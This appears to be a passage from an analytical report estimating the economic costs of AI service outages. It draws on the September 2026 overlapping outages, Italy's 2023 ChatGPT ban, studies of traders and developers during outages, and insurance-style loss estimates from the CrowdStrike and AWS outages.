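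Wu's figures on causes are the most relevant to whether services fail together, but they may rest on very few cases. Among the disruptions with a stated cause, faults at an upstream cloud company accounted for 27%, changes to software or settings for 20%, overload for 19%, software bugs for 15% and network routing for 14%. If the 27% held for all AI disruptions, rivals that share a cloud host would often fail together. However, 95% of the providers' status reports give no root cause. If the same is true of the 709 disruptions, only about 35 have a stated cause, and about ten of those were attributed to a cloud company. Providers may also be more willing to name a cause when another company is at fault, which would make the 27% too high.

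### The overlapping outages of September 3, 2026

On the morning of September 3, 2026, US time, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all had outages within a few hours. The timeline below combines times from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* and a note by Tauschek, an analyst at the advisory firm Info-Tech, in *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*. The Cursor entry comes from Pingoru's *Elevated errors for Anthropic Models* (2026).

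| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:23 | Errors begin on several Claude models |
| 13:30 | Grok fails on the web, in its apps and through its API |
| 14:17 | Cursor, a coding tool that uses Claude, reports errors caused by Anthropic |
| 14:43 | A routing error locks some users out of ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex |
| 14:45 to 15:15 | Complaints about Gemini rise and some requests to its API fail |
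| 15:17 | OpenAI fixes the routing error, but more errors follow |
| 16:16 | Claude recovers |
| 16:55 | OpenAI declares its incident over |
| about 17:00 | Grok recovers |

The three confirmed incidents were all open for 93 minutes, from 14:43 to 16:16. Google never announced a problem with Gemini (Schoon, 2026, *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages*), so someone counting failures from status pages would find three, while someone using user reports might find four.

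A common dependency probably explains why Claude and Grok failed together. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok and which many records still call xAI, blamed an outage at its computing center in Memphis, Tennessee, and apologized to its "compute partners" (Bell, 2026, *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*). Anthropic, one of those partners, rents all the capacity of a SpaceX data center called Colossus 1 (ITPro, *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add on*). Anthropic spoke only of an "infrastructure issue", and its engineers had identified the cause by 13:41 (Pulsetic, 2026, *Elevated errors for multiple models*). Such a quick diagnosis would fit a conspicuous cause such as a loss of power.

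The following week, it emerged that construction work had hit a power line and cut off the Memphis site, according to 杨 in *SpaceX全面调整AI数据中心建设模式*, a Chinese article that relays reporting by The Information. SpaceX reportedly acknowledged that the outage also affected Anthropic and Google, which rent computers from it. The article adds that SpaceX's first two data centers opened with a fraction of the backup equipment that other large operators install. SpaceX leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic after struggling to use it for Grok, according to Constantin (2026) in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. Grok and Claude may therefore run in separate buildings, though one damaged power line could have affected both.

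Nothing comparable connects OpenAI to Memphis. AWS, Microsoft Azure and Cloudflare, which many AI companies use, reported no major outages that morning. Some people on X suggested that Claude and Grok users had switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it. Something similar may have happened in June 2024, when ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity failed on the same morning. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) reported that a surge in requests had put Perplexity over capacity.

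The theory fits the order of events in 2026, since OpenAI's trouble began more than an hour after the others'. But OpenAI blamed a routing error and fixed it in 34 minutes, while Claude and Grok were still down and any displaced users would still have been arriving. Unusual traffic could have triggered that error or the second round of errors later, and OpenAI has not explained the underlying fault. The theory fits Gemini better. Its half hour of trouble coincided almost exactly with OpenAI's routing error and began more than an hour after the Memphis outage, so it could have come from ChatGPT users looking for a substitute.

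Coincidence is a more plausible explanation for OpenAI's part in the September 3 overlap than it may seem. By Wu's count, Anthropic was having a disruption about 5.2% of the time and OpenAI about 5.5%. If their failures were independent, they would overlap for about two hours a month, and most of that would go unnoticed because the disruptions were mild. With xAI included, chance alone would produce a three-way overlap as long as the one on September 3 about once every four years.

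A stricter measure makes it look less likely that the services failed together by chance. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives the providers' own uptime figures for the preceding 90 days as 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.4% for claude.ai. Independent failures at those rates would overlap for less than three minutes a quarter. But both calculations assume that failures are spread evenly over the day. They probably cluster in US working hours, when demand peaks and engineers release changes, which would make chance overlaps more common. Most likely, the power failure hit Claude and Grok, and OpenAI had an unrelated outage the same morning, but the public evidence doesn't rule out an overload.

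### What a second subscription is worth

An uptime of 99.4% means about 53 hours of downtime a year. If a firm whose model has that uptime buys a second model with 99.64% uptime as a fallback, the time it still spends without service depends on how much the two models' downtime overlaps.

| Share of the first model's downtime when the second is also down | Hours a year with neither |
|---|---|
| 0.36% (independent failures) | 0.2 |
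| 5% | 2.6 |
| 20% | 10.5 |
| 50% | 26 |

If the failures are independent, a firm with a second subscription is without a model for only about 11 minutes a year. If 5% of the downtime is shared, that time is 14 times as long, so a firm that assumed independence would badly underestimate its remaining downtime. The second subscription is still useful, because it removes four fifths of the downtime even if 20% is shared.

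The firm can't easily tell which row of the table it is in. A customer with contracts for both Claude and Grok on September 3 had two suppliers with separate models and status pages, yet both failed within minutes of each other. Tauschek cites an earlier case from June 2025, when a faulty policy update at Google Cloud also disabled several Cloudflare services because Cloudflare relied on outside storage that failed too. The AWS failure of October 2025 similarly disrupted ChatGPT. Tauschek advises firms to trace the hosts, network services and login systems behind each model before they count two models as independent.

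Wu's registry is public, so researchers could use it to estimate how often each pair of providers fails together. A low average would be only partly reassuring, because most of the recorded incidents are small and local.

### From hours to losses

These records measure how long a service was impaired, which can be a poor guide to loss. In a notice about outages at Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, the University of Iowa told its users that it had "not observed direct impacts" on them. Perhaps few people needed the services at the time, or they waited or switched. An outage record would show the same hours in each case.

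The first adjustment is for how much of the service failed. Suppose 20% of requests fail at random during a three-hour incident, and a software firm's program retries each failed request once. Only 4% of requests then fail twice, which is equivalent to about seven minutes of complete downtime. But if the incident completely stops the one model version that the firm's product is built on, the firm loses the full three hours. Status pages seldom give enough information to tell these cases apart, so an estimate needs error rates for each model, from the provider or from customers' logs.

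Even accurate records of outage hours supply only H in the formula. The other inputs have to come from the dependents, who know how much of their work stopped at that hour, whether their fallbacks worked and how much work they made up later. A provider can count the requests it failed to answer, but it can't tell whether a request was for part of a patient's discharge papers or a student's joke. Researchers can estimate some of these quantities by comparing what people do during outages with what they do at other times, as Wu did for developers of blockchain trading software.

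## Natural experiments: what users stopped doing when AI was unavailable

Comparing how much people get done with and without an AI tool is a poor way to estimate what users lose in an outage. People who adopt a tool may already differ from others in skill, motivation or the demands of their work, as Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Code*. An interruption avoids this problem, much as natural disasters did in the supply-chain studies, because it takes the tool away from all its users at once. Economists call this a natural experiment because it works much like a trial, though nobody arranged it for research.

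Researchers need to estimate what people would have done if the tool had kept working. For an outage, they can compare usual activity during the same hours on nearby days. When a service disappears from only one country, they can use difference-in-differences. If, for example, developers' output fell by 8% in Italy, which lost the service, and by 3% in France, which kept it, over the same weeks, researchers would attribute the extra 5 percentage points to the loss. This assumes that output would have fallen by the same percentage in both countries if Italy had kept the service.

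The cause of the interruption must also be unrelated to how busy people are. A ban on privacy grounds meets this condition fairly well, but outages meet it less well because overload causes some of them and is most likely when people have a lot to do. Activity during such an outage might look normal when it would otherwise have been unusually high, so comparing it with normal activity would understate the outage's effect.

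### Trading software on Ethereum

Wu used the AIDA registry to study traders on Ethereum, a blockchain, or public ledger that many computers keep jointly. Ethereum also stores programs called contracts and runs them on request. Some traders run arbitrage bots, which look for a token selling at $100 in one market and $101 in another, then use a contract to buy and sell it in a single transaction. The ledger records each contract's release and every trade the contract makes, so Wu could tell whether an AI outage stopped people from writing trading software or stopped the software from trading.

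The main sample consists of 8,997 addresses, or account identifiers, from January 2025 to October 2026. For each day, Wu counted the addresses that released a new trading contract and fitted an equation of this form:

expected number = exp(a + b₀H₀ + b₁H₁ + b₂H₂ + b₃H₃ + weekday + month)

H₀ is the number of hours that day when Anthropic or OpenAI had a disruption, and H₁, H₂ and H₃ are the same count for one, two and three days earlier. The last two terms allow for quiet weekends and for changes from month to month. The effect of an eight-hour disruption is exp(8b₀) on the same day's releases, and exp(8b₁), exp(8b₂) and exp(8b₃) on releases one, two and three days later.

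| Time since an eight-hour disruption | Addresses releasing a trading contract (normal = 1) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | 0.67 | 0.49 to 0.92 |
| One day later | 0.82 | 0.57 to 1.17 |
| Two days later | 0.66 | 0.51 to 0.86 |
| Three days later | 1.23 | 0.90 to 1.69 |
| Total over the four days | 15.3% fewer | 0.1% to 30.6% fewer |

Wu attributes the two dips to the stages software passes through before release. An outage delays contracts in final testing, which would have come out that day, and half-written contracts, which would have come out two days later. The delayed work then appears on the third day.

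The intervals are wide because releases are rare. Traders in the sample released about 2,700 such contracts in 650 days, or roughly four a day, so a fall of a third means about one fewer release that day. Most disruptions were also much shorter than eight hours. By the same equation, a 3.6-hour disruption, the average for the two companies, would cut that day's releases by about 16%.

The results also give a rough value for M, the share of lost work that people make up later. Over the first three days, the traders' releases fell short by 0.85 of a normal day's total. On the fourth day they exceeded the usual number by 0.23 of a day's total, recovering about a quarter of the shortfall. Some of the remaining releases may have come out later, in days the equation doesn't cover. When Wu compared isolated outages with equally long periods right after them, releases in the recovery period were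 about twice the normal rate, more than enough to make up the loss. But the interval for that figure is 0.51 to 5.07, so the data are consistent with both full catch-up and none.

Something other than AI could have caused the drop, so Wu checked several alternatives. Allowing for cloud outages on the same day barely changed the estimate, at 0.66. Four other ways of identifying trading bots' addresses gave estimates between 0.62 and 0.73. The same traders' releases of all lasting contracts, over 90% of which were unrelated to trading, were at 0.94 of normal, with an interval that includes no change. Wu takes this as evidence that the outages affected trading software rather than the whole blockchain. The result is a little puzzling, since one might expect developers who rely on AI to use it for their other contracts too. Perhaps those contracts are mostly routine copies that need little new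 code.

An hour-by-hour comparison gives weaker support. Releases were at 68% of their normal rate during OpenAI's disruptions, but at 96% during disruptions at any of the 17 AI companies, with an interval from 67% to 138%. These traders may have relied mainly on OpenAI's tools, or the OpenAI result may be partly due to chance. On Base, a cheaper blockchain connected to Ethereum, 12% fewer traders than usual released a trading contract two days after an eight-hour disruption. Wu tested many outcomes on the two blockchains, and a few would look meaningful by chance. Still, the delayed drop on the second day appears on both.

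Bots already in operation kept trading. During disruptions at any of the AI companies, the number of arbitrage trades was 0.99 of normal, with an interval from 0.96 to 1.02. That makes sense, because a winning bot has to decide within milliseconds and a call to a language model takes several seconds. The evidence is less clear for bots that close out loans when the borrower's collateral has lost too much value. These liquidations ran at about half their usual rate during disruptions in Wu's full sample, and at a quarter in a smaller sample that screened out cloud outages more strictly. Wu does not explain the drop. It could reflect a few calm days, since liquidations come in bursts when prices fall. It also did not consistently begin and end with the outages.

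A company can therefore depend on AI in two ways, with very different losses. If the software firm in the clinic example uses AI only to write its program, an eight-hour outage delays the next version and the clinic notices nothing. If the program calls a model to draft each note, the clinic stops getting drafts within seconds. In either case, the firm would say in a survey that it depends heavily on AI. The difference shrinks in a long suspension, because a firm that can't fix or update its product for months will eventually fail its customers too.

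In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied customer-support agents who used an AI assistant. According to Wu's summary, agents who had used it for several months kept their faster pace even when it was down, which suggests they had learned part of what it did. For workers like these, D, the share of work that needs the service, is smaller than the productivity gain from AI would suggest. This probably applies less to someone who hands over a whole task and never sees how the model did it.

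### Stock trading during ChatGPT outages

Stock exchanges record every trade to a fraction of a second, so researchers can look for the effects of outages too short to show up in most other data. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, found that US trading volume fell significantly while ChatGPT was down. They studied eight major outages during trading hours between February and August 2023, which lasted from 18 minutes to about four hours and averaged about two hours.

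Two articles from Singapore Management University, where the three researchers did the study, disagree on how much trading volume fell during the outages. Chong, in *Generative AI and the stock market*, gives roughly 10% of average volume, while Lee, in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, gives roughly 6%. Even 6% is surprisingly large for a product less than a year old. The study covers many trades but only eight outages, so a couple of unusually quiet afternoons could have changed the result considerably.

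The pattern of the decline makes it more believable that the outage caused it. The decline was larger for companies that had released news shortly before or during the outage, and for companies whose shareholders included more funds that trade frequently. It also began about 30 minutes after ChatGPT failed. Investors were apparently using the chatbot to make sense of news, not to place orders, so they could carry on for a while with what they had already read. If other people who consult a chatbot behave similarly, a 20-minute outage may have little effect on them, but it would immediately affect a product that calls the model for every request.

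*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) examines trading by individual (retail) investors during 21 full ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024. It covers 2,340 stocks that these investors trade actively and compares each five-minute interval of an outage with the same interval on the previous five trading days. During outages, retail trading volume fell by 5.6% and the number of trades by 6.3% relative to those days. The result held after excluding days with company news or major economic announcements, and a placebo test found no effect.

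Some investors may have switched to another chatbot, in which case the figures understate how much they relied on AI in general. Cheng told Lee that large institutions use several AI tools, so fears that losing one would shut down the market were "unwarranted because competing tools are available". That implies a high F, the share of work that a fallback covers. But it assumes that the alternatives are working, and outages can overlap, as they did in September 2026.

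*Do LLMs Make Markets More Efficient?* (Lu, Xu and Vulicevic, 2026) could help test the assumption that rival services are good fallbacks. According to LeCompte's *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?*, the study covers ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from March 2023 to November 2025 and separates severe outages at one provider from outages at several. It measures how share prices respond to news when an outage lasts beyond the close of trading. If rivals are good fallbacks, only outages at several providers should change that response much. Most similar research lacks this comparison. Wu notes that earlier event studies, including Paydarzarnaghi and Rakowski's *Do AI outages disrupt financial markets?* (2026), covered only one or two providers and did not sort outages by cause.

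None of these falls in trading measures economic loss. A broker loses commission when customers trade less, but the customers may be no worse off, and some may be better off if they avoid a bad trade. Equating less activity with harm could therefore be misleading. He also found that short-term volatility in the stocks was 9% lower during outages, and one measure of the cost of trading was 4.4% lower. The strongest common pattern in price movements across the market explained 11% of the variation during outages, compared with 17% at other times. He concludes that ChatGPT leads many retail investors to similar opinions, so they overreact together. The evidence for overreaction is weaker than the evidence for lower trading because several estimates are barely distinguishable from zero.

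Other researchers think ChatGPT outages make share prices less informative. Cheng and colleagues found that AI-assisted trading made share prices reflect companies' prospects better in the long run. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* reports that prices absorbed information more slowly during outages. It also proposes that both views could be right, because AI makes prices more accurate while few people use it and less accurate once many investors make the same mistakes. Until researchers settle this, estimates of an outage's external cost should probably leave out this effect, since it could either help or harm everyone else.

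The trading studies are mainly useful as evidence that people depended on the service. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) reports that retail investors' trades began to match AI-generated sentiment about stocks almost immediately after ChatGPT's release, and that the match fell away during outages. A study like this can reveal users whom no provider or customer list would identify, but it can't measure what they lost.

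### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On March 31, 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for internet addresses in Italy after the country's data protection authority objected to its handling of personal data. It restored the service on April 28, after adding age checks and a way for users to object to the use of their data in training. The suspension came without warning, and although most observers expected the service to return, nobody knew when. It lasted far longer than an ordinary outage, and researchers could compare Italy with neighboring countries, which were unaffected.

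*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), the first study of Italy's ChatGPT ban, appeared within three weeks of its start. It followed about 8,000 people in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. Among Italian users who listed an employer or other organization, the chance of releasing finished software fell by about 50% on the first two working days of the ban, then recovered. Broader measures of their activity showed no clear change.

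Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) then replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*. They studied over 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and looked at the last four working days before the ban and the first four during it. They found no significant change in overall output. The daily chance that a user would close an issue (a reported bug or task) fell by about a third, from a base of only 1.4%. Less experienced users (those with newer accounts) became about 10% more likely to record some work on the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their code. ChatGPT may have been slowing novices down with its mistakes or distracting them.

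Bonabi and colleagues studied the whole ban and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal during the eight weeks before the ban, the four weeks it lasted and the four weeks after. Losing ChatGPT cut a combined count of new projects, code changes and proposed changes by 6.4%, and the drop was largest among less experienced developers. Developers' use of new programming languages fell by 8.4%. When access returned, reviews and discussions of other people's code increased by 9.6%.

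Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days are too few to capture work that goes through cycles of design, coding and testing. This is a reasonable objection, but it requires the loss to have grown over time. The margin of error in Kreitmeir and Raschky's main result allows for a fall of at most about 4% in the share of users active on a given day. A growing loss is plausible if developers could finish current projects without help but struggled to start new ones. But more people should have found ways around the ban as it went on, which would have reduced the loss. The studies also measure output differently, since one records whether a user did any work that day and the other counts how much work they did. Anything else that affected Italian developers in April 2023 could also have influenced the longer study.

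Developers had several ways around the ban. A virtual private network (VPN) makes a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) estimated that on the first working day of the ban, Italy's share of searches for VPNs was 52 points higher, on Google's scale of 0 to 100, than it would otherwise have been. Use of unlisted connections to Tor, a network that hides a user's location, rose by about 9% that week. GitHub Copilot, a coding tool based on OpenAI's models, also kept working. Many companies prohibit VPNs on their networks, which may be why only users who belonged to an organization released less software. Because of these workarounds, the studies probably understate what developers would have lost if nobody had been able to reach ChatGPT. If a provider switches off a model worldwide, a VPN can't restore access, although customers now have more rival models than they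 did then.

Investors reacted much more strongly than developers did. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, matched 228 listed Italian firms with 228 firms elsewhere in the European Union and the UK that were in the same industries and had similar size and profitability. They compared firms in the industries that AI could affect most, such as information and professional services, with less exposed firms. Relative to less exposed firms, the exposed firms' shares did 8.7 percentage points worse in Italy than elsewhere during the ban. Other ways of measuring exposure gave broadly similar figures. Young and small firms also did worse than old and large ones, but the ban had no detectable effect on the Italian market as a whole.

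More than half of the 8.7 points came from gains outside Italy, where exposed firms beat less exposed ones by 4.7 points. Exposed Italian firms trailed other Italian firms by only about 4 points. Difference-in-differences relies on the assumption that exposed Italian firms would have shared the foreign gains without the ban. That may be right, since enthusiasm about AI was lifting such stocks at the time. But the calculation gives large companies more weight, so unrelated news about a few of them could also have affected the result.

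Unlike GitHub activity, which records the work people did that month, a share price reflects the profits investors expect over many years. If a company's shares are worth 15 years of its profits, losing an entire month's profit would reduce their value by less than 0.6%. A fall of 8.7% equals about 16 months of profit, far more than the work lost in a four-week ban could plausibly explain. Investors may have feared that Italy would restrict AI again, leaving its companies behind for years. The exposed firms' shares did not noticeably recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned, which fits this explanation. The 8.7% fall is therefore a poor estimate of what a temporary suspension costs, though it may indicate how much investors worry about losing AI permanently.

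The same researchers also found that financial analysts based in Italy issued fewer forecasts during the ban than foreign analysts covering the same companies. In the published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues used software that detects AI-written text and found less of it in the Italian analysts' work. This shows that the ban reduced their use of AI despite the workarounds. Researchers in the GitHub studies could not observe who had been using ChatGPT, so they had to assume that losing access to it caused any change.

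### Turning lost activity into a cost

Converting these results into dollars requires several assumptions, illustrated here with an invented example. A firm employs 100 developers who each add $100 of value an hour, so their work in an eight-hour day is normally worth $80,000. Its AI coding tools fail for one full working day. The table applies four findings to the firm. One is from a field experiment cited by Bonabi and colleagues, in which developers with Copilot completed about 26% more tasks. Losing a gain of that size would reduce current output by 21%.

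| Evidence applied to the firm | Work lost | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| First four working days of the Italian ban | none detected | $0 |
| All four weeks of the Italian ban | 6.4% of one day | $5,100 |
| Field experiment with Copilot | 21% of one day | $16,500 |
| Eight-hour disruption, Ethereum traders | 15.3% of four days | $49,000 |

The highest figure is almost certainly too high. It equals 61% of a day's work, which is hard to believe for a tool that raises output by about a quarter. It is probably inflated because a release is only the last step in a project. An outage that takes two hours from a developer can delay a release by a day, but the code written earlier is still there. The figure is also very uncertain, since Wu's interval for the four-day loss translates into a range of $320 to $98,000.

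The Italian figure of $5,100 may be too low for a firm whose developers all use AI, because it averages over everyone in the data, including people who never used ChatGPT or who got around the ban. If only 30% of Italian developers lost a tool they used, an overall fall of 6.4% would mean a fall of 21% among them, the same as in the Copilot experiment. This dilution may help explain a pattern in *AI and jobs*, a review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025). They found that AI raised productivity by 20% to 60% in controlled trials and by 15% to 30% in field experiments, but generally by less in natural experiments. They see the gap as a sign that organizations have trouble fitting AI into their work, which could also be true.

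An estimate of $5,000 to $16,500 therefore seems more reasonable for this firm, before counting any work made up later. If its developers made up a quarter of the lost work, as the Ethereum traders may have done by the third day after a disruption, the estimate would fall to about $4,000 to $12,000. Both estimates assume that a 1% fall in activity reduces value by 1%. The loss could be smaller if developers skip their least important tasks, or far larger if the outage delays an urgent security fix. The economy could lose close to nothing from the Ethereum traders' disruptions, because a rival's bot may take the profit that a trader misses when a contract is late.

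The firm's developers would also have to resemble the people in the studies. Those who used ChatGPT in early 2023 had chosen to try a product a few months old, and the developers on GitHub were working on public projects. Blockchain traders are a small and highly technical group. Dependence may also have changed since the Italian ban. Wu found no clear difference between the effects of disruptions in 2025 and 2026, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large difference.

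Nearly all these events lasted hours, and the longest lasted four weeks, so applying the result to a suspension of several months requires another assumption. Multiplying the one-day cost by 60 working days could overstate the total, because developers would have time to switch to another model or relearn old methods. It could also understate the total, because they could no longer wait for the tool to come back and would run out of work they could easily postpone.

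The $5,000 to $16,500 also covers only the firm itself. GitHub records what developers do, and a stock exchange records what investors do, but neither records the delay for a customer who waited an extra day for a working program. The Italian ban was particularly uninformative about indirect dependents, because it blocked ChatGPT but left at least one major product based on OpenAI's models available. To measure the clinic's loss in the same way, researchers would need its records, such as when doctors signed each note, and would need to know which provider's outages to compare them with.

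## Loss estimates from cloud and software outages

Insurers want to know what an outage costs because one failure at a large supplier can bring claims from thousands of policyholders on the same day. The firms that advise them, called risk modellers, developed their methods for cloud hosts and widely used software, whose failures, like AI outages, stop many unrelated businesses at once. News reports often present the modellers' figures within days as "the loss", though the figures can measure different things.

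### From an outage to an insurance claim

A modeller starts by listing the firms exposed to the failed supplier. One way is to scan each company's network from outside for traces of the suppliers it uses. Another is to monitor the services themselves. Parametrix, which models outages and sells insurance against them, monitors over 7,000 providers of online services to see which are having problems, according to its *AWS us-east-1 Outage* (2025).

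The modeller then estimates each firm's revenue at risk per hour from its size, the time of day and how much of its business depends on the supplier, and multiplies this by the hours lost. CyberCube, another modeller, separates the supplier's downtime from each company's own. A firm with a second host may be working again long before the supplier is, while another may need hours to restart its systems after the supplier has recovered.

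Finally, the modeller applies the terms of each firm's insurance policy. The waiting period is the time an interruption must last before cover begins, and the limit is the most the insurer will pay. According to Actuarial Review, cover for a supplier's failure often has a waiting period of eight hours or more and a separate, lower limit.

The table shows these steps for an invented online shop that sells $100,000 of goods an hour. Its host is down for 10 hours, and the shop needs two more hours to restart. The policy covers only the hours after the first eight.

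| Measure | How it is reached | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue at risk | 12 hours at $100,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Lost revenue | minus the quarter of orders that customers place later | $900,000 |
| Lost value added | minus the 60% of sales that goes on buying the goods | $360,000 |
| Loss after the waiting period | the last 4 of the 12 hours | $120,000 |
| Insured loss | the policy's limit for supplier failures | $100,000 |

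The largest figure is 12 times the smallest, and a journalist could report any of them as the cost of the outage. The external cost is the shop's lost value added plus any value added its suppliers lose. The insurer's $100,000 does not reduce this total, because it only moves part of the loss from the shop to the insurer.

Insured loss can also be zero when the real loss is substantial. If the shop had recovered after exactly eight hours, it would have lost $240,000 of value added and received no insurance payout.

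Business interruption (income lost while a firm cannot operate normally) makes up most of what insurers expect to pay for such outages. Claims Journal's *Catastrophe Scenarios Highlight Need to Better Understand Cyber Risk* (2019) reported an exercise that applied CyberCube's scenarios to a hypothetical $2.6 billion portfolio of cyber insurance. Business interruption accounted for 92% of the insured cost of a long outage at a major cloud provider.

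### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On July 19, 2024, the security software company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed Windows machines around the world. The update used 21 input fields, but CrowdStrike's software supplied only 20. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within hours, but technicians had to repair many of the machines one at a time, so some companies took days to recover.

Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly from the CrowdStrike outage. The outage disrupted about a quarter of these companies, so the average loss per affected company was around $44 million.

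The losses varied widely by industry. In a press release, Parametrix put them at about $860 million for six airlines and $36 million for the manufacturing sector's 130 companies. That is about 40 hours of revenue for the airlines and less than six minutes for the manufacturers. Multiplying revenue per hour by the length of the outage would therefore have given a badly wrong estimate for at least one of these industries. A modeller also has to know how much of each firm's work stopped, which is D in the cost formula.

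Firms within the same industry recovered at very different speeds. In a securities filing that August, Delta Air Lines put its loss at about $500 million. It lost $380 million of revenue, largely through refunds and compensation, and spent another $170 million on items such as passengers' expenses and extra crew costs. But it saved $50 million on fuel because it canceled about 7,000 flights over five days. If both Delta's figure and Parametrix's are right, the other five airlines lost an average of $72 million each. However, Parametrix published its estimate before Delta had reported anything, so it may have assumed a faster recovery for Delta and put the industry's total too low.

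Part of Delta's $500 million loss was a gain for the airlines that took its passengers. But the figure includes passengers' lost time only to the extent that Delta paid them for it.

The limits of a dollar figure are clearer in hospitals. A study in *JAMA Network Open* found that the CrowdStrike update interrupted digital services in at least 759 US hospitals, as reported in Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates*. The researchers identified 1,098 disrupted services and classed 239 as patient-facing, 169 as relevant to hospital operations and 58 as relevant to research.

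Parametrix also found that health care had the highest losses of any sector. But its estimate covers Fortune 500 companies, and most American hospitals are nonprofit or public, so Parametrix and the hospital study cover largely different organizations. The hospital study also counts disrupted services without measuring how the disruptions affected people. A disrupted appointment page counts the same as a disrupted page of test results, and neither the study's count nor the $5.4 billion includes the cost of a delayed diagnosis.

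Parametrix estimated that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of the $5.4 billion, or $0.54 billion to $1.08 billion, because large companies have low policy limits and bear much of the risk themselves. Fortune (2024) reported estimates of $300 million to $1 billion from the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter and $400 million to $1.5 billion from CyberCube. These ranges overlap, but they are too wide to give a useful estimate of the total loss. If insurance covers 10% to 20% of losses, an insured loss between $300 million and $1.5 billion implies a total between $1.5 billion and $15 billion.

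The percentage would also differ for small firms. According to Parametrix, they tend to choose policy limits with lawsuits in mind, so they often have more interruption cover than they need.

The $5.4 billion excludes the effects on indirect dependents, the customers of the affected companies. Parametrix thought these effects would have been larger if more software firms had failed. Most software firms run their cloud servers on Linux, which the CrowdStrike update did not affect. On the day of the outage, about 700 of the 6,000 technology companies that Parametrix monitored reported an interruption, compared with about 300 on an ordinary working day. Some earlier cloud outages had disrupted more than 1,000. An AI provider sells heavily to software firms, so its failure would disrupt the sector that the update left mostly unaffected. Parametrix advised insurers not to rely solely on this event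 when modelling failures of cloud providers.

### The AWS outage of October 20, 2025

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes this failure in detail. DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. Computers reach it by looking up its network addresses in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book. One program regularly draws up a new list of addresses, and three copies of a second program publish it.

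Late on October 19, Pacific time, one copy of the system that automatically updates DynamoDB's addresses in AWS's Northern Virginia region was running unusually slowly and replaced a newer address list with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old list because it was out of date, which removed every address for DynamoDB in the region. The system could not repair the empty entry, so engineers had to do it by hand.

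The addresses were missing from 11:48 p.m. to 2:25 a.m., but problems continued after they were restored. The system that starts new virtual servers depends on DynamoDB and had gradually lost contact with the physical machines it manages. When the database came back, the system had to reconnect to so many machines that its attempts timed out before finishing. AWS had no established procedure for this and did not restore contact with all of them until 5:28 a.m. New servers then started without working network connections because a backlog of settings had built up. Automatic health checks treated this as equipment failure and took usable capacity out of service. The event ended at 2:20 p.m., about fourteen and a half hours after it began.

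Individual customers may have lost fewer than fourteen and a half hours. Servers that were already running when the failure began kept running, though programs on them could not reach the database. A company with a fixed number of servers might have been back to normal in under three hours, most of them in the middle of the American night, while a company that adds servers each morning to meet demand could have had trouble until the afternoon. Parametrix found that transportation, trading and logistics companies suffered most for this reason. H, the number of hours lost, can therefore differ greatly between two dependents of the same provider, but a status page gives only one figure for the outage.

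The companies affected included Venmo, Lyft, Roblox, Snapchat and McDonald's. Some precautions that customers or AWS had taken failed. Customers of Redshift, an AWS data service, had trouble in every region for about an hour and a half because the service checked one kind of login through Virginia. AWS's support site switched to another region as designed, but a faulty account system then locked legitimate customers out. But customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use those copies. Cardwell, the former UnitedHealth security chief, told Bloomberg Government that many companies had made their critical applications resilient "and they weren't screaming."

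### Four estimates of the AWS loss

Within about a week of the AWS outage, public estimates of its cost ranged from tens of millions of dollars to hundreds of billions. CyberCube put insured losses worldwide at $38 million to $581 million. Parametrix put all financial losses to US companies at $500 million to $650 million. Tenscope, a design agency, estimated that eight companies together lost about $75 million an hour, including $72.8 million at Amazon itself, according to The Express Tribune's *AWS outage leads to estimated losses of $75 million per hour*. Mehdi Daoudi, who runs the internet-monitoring firm Catchpoint, told CNN that the financial impact would "easily reach into the hundreds of billions" (*Amazon's DNS problem knocked out half the web, likely costing billions*).

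| Source | Estimate | Whose loss | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberCube | $38 million to $581 million | insurers worldwide | model of policies and exposed firms |
| Parametrix | $500 million to $650 million | US companies | monitoring data and a loss model |
| Tenscope | $75 million an hour | eight companies, mostly Amazon | apparently annual revenue divided by hours |
| Daoudi | hundreds of billions of dollars | workers and businesses generally | no calculation given |

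Tenscope appears to have divided Amazon's 2024 sales, about $638 billion, by the 8,760 hours in a year to get $72.8 million an hour. That calculation assumes that Amazon sold nothing anywhere in the world during the outage and recovered none of those sales later. AWS reported failures of particular services, mostly in one region, so the figure is far too high for Amazon. Tenscope's total is also of very little use for estimating dependents' losses, because the other seven companies together account for only about $2 million an hour.

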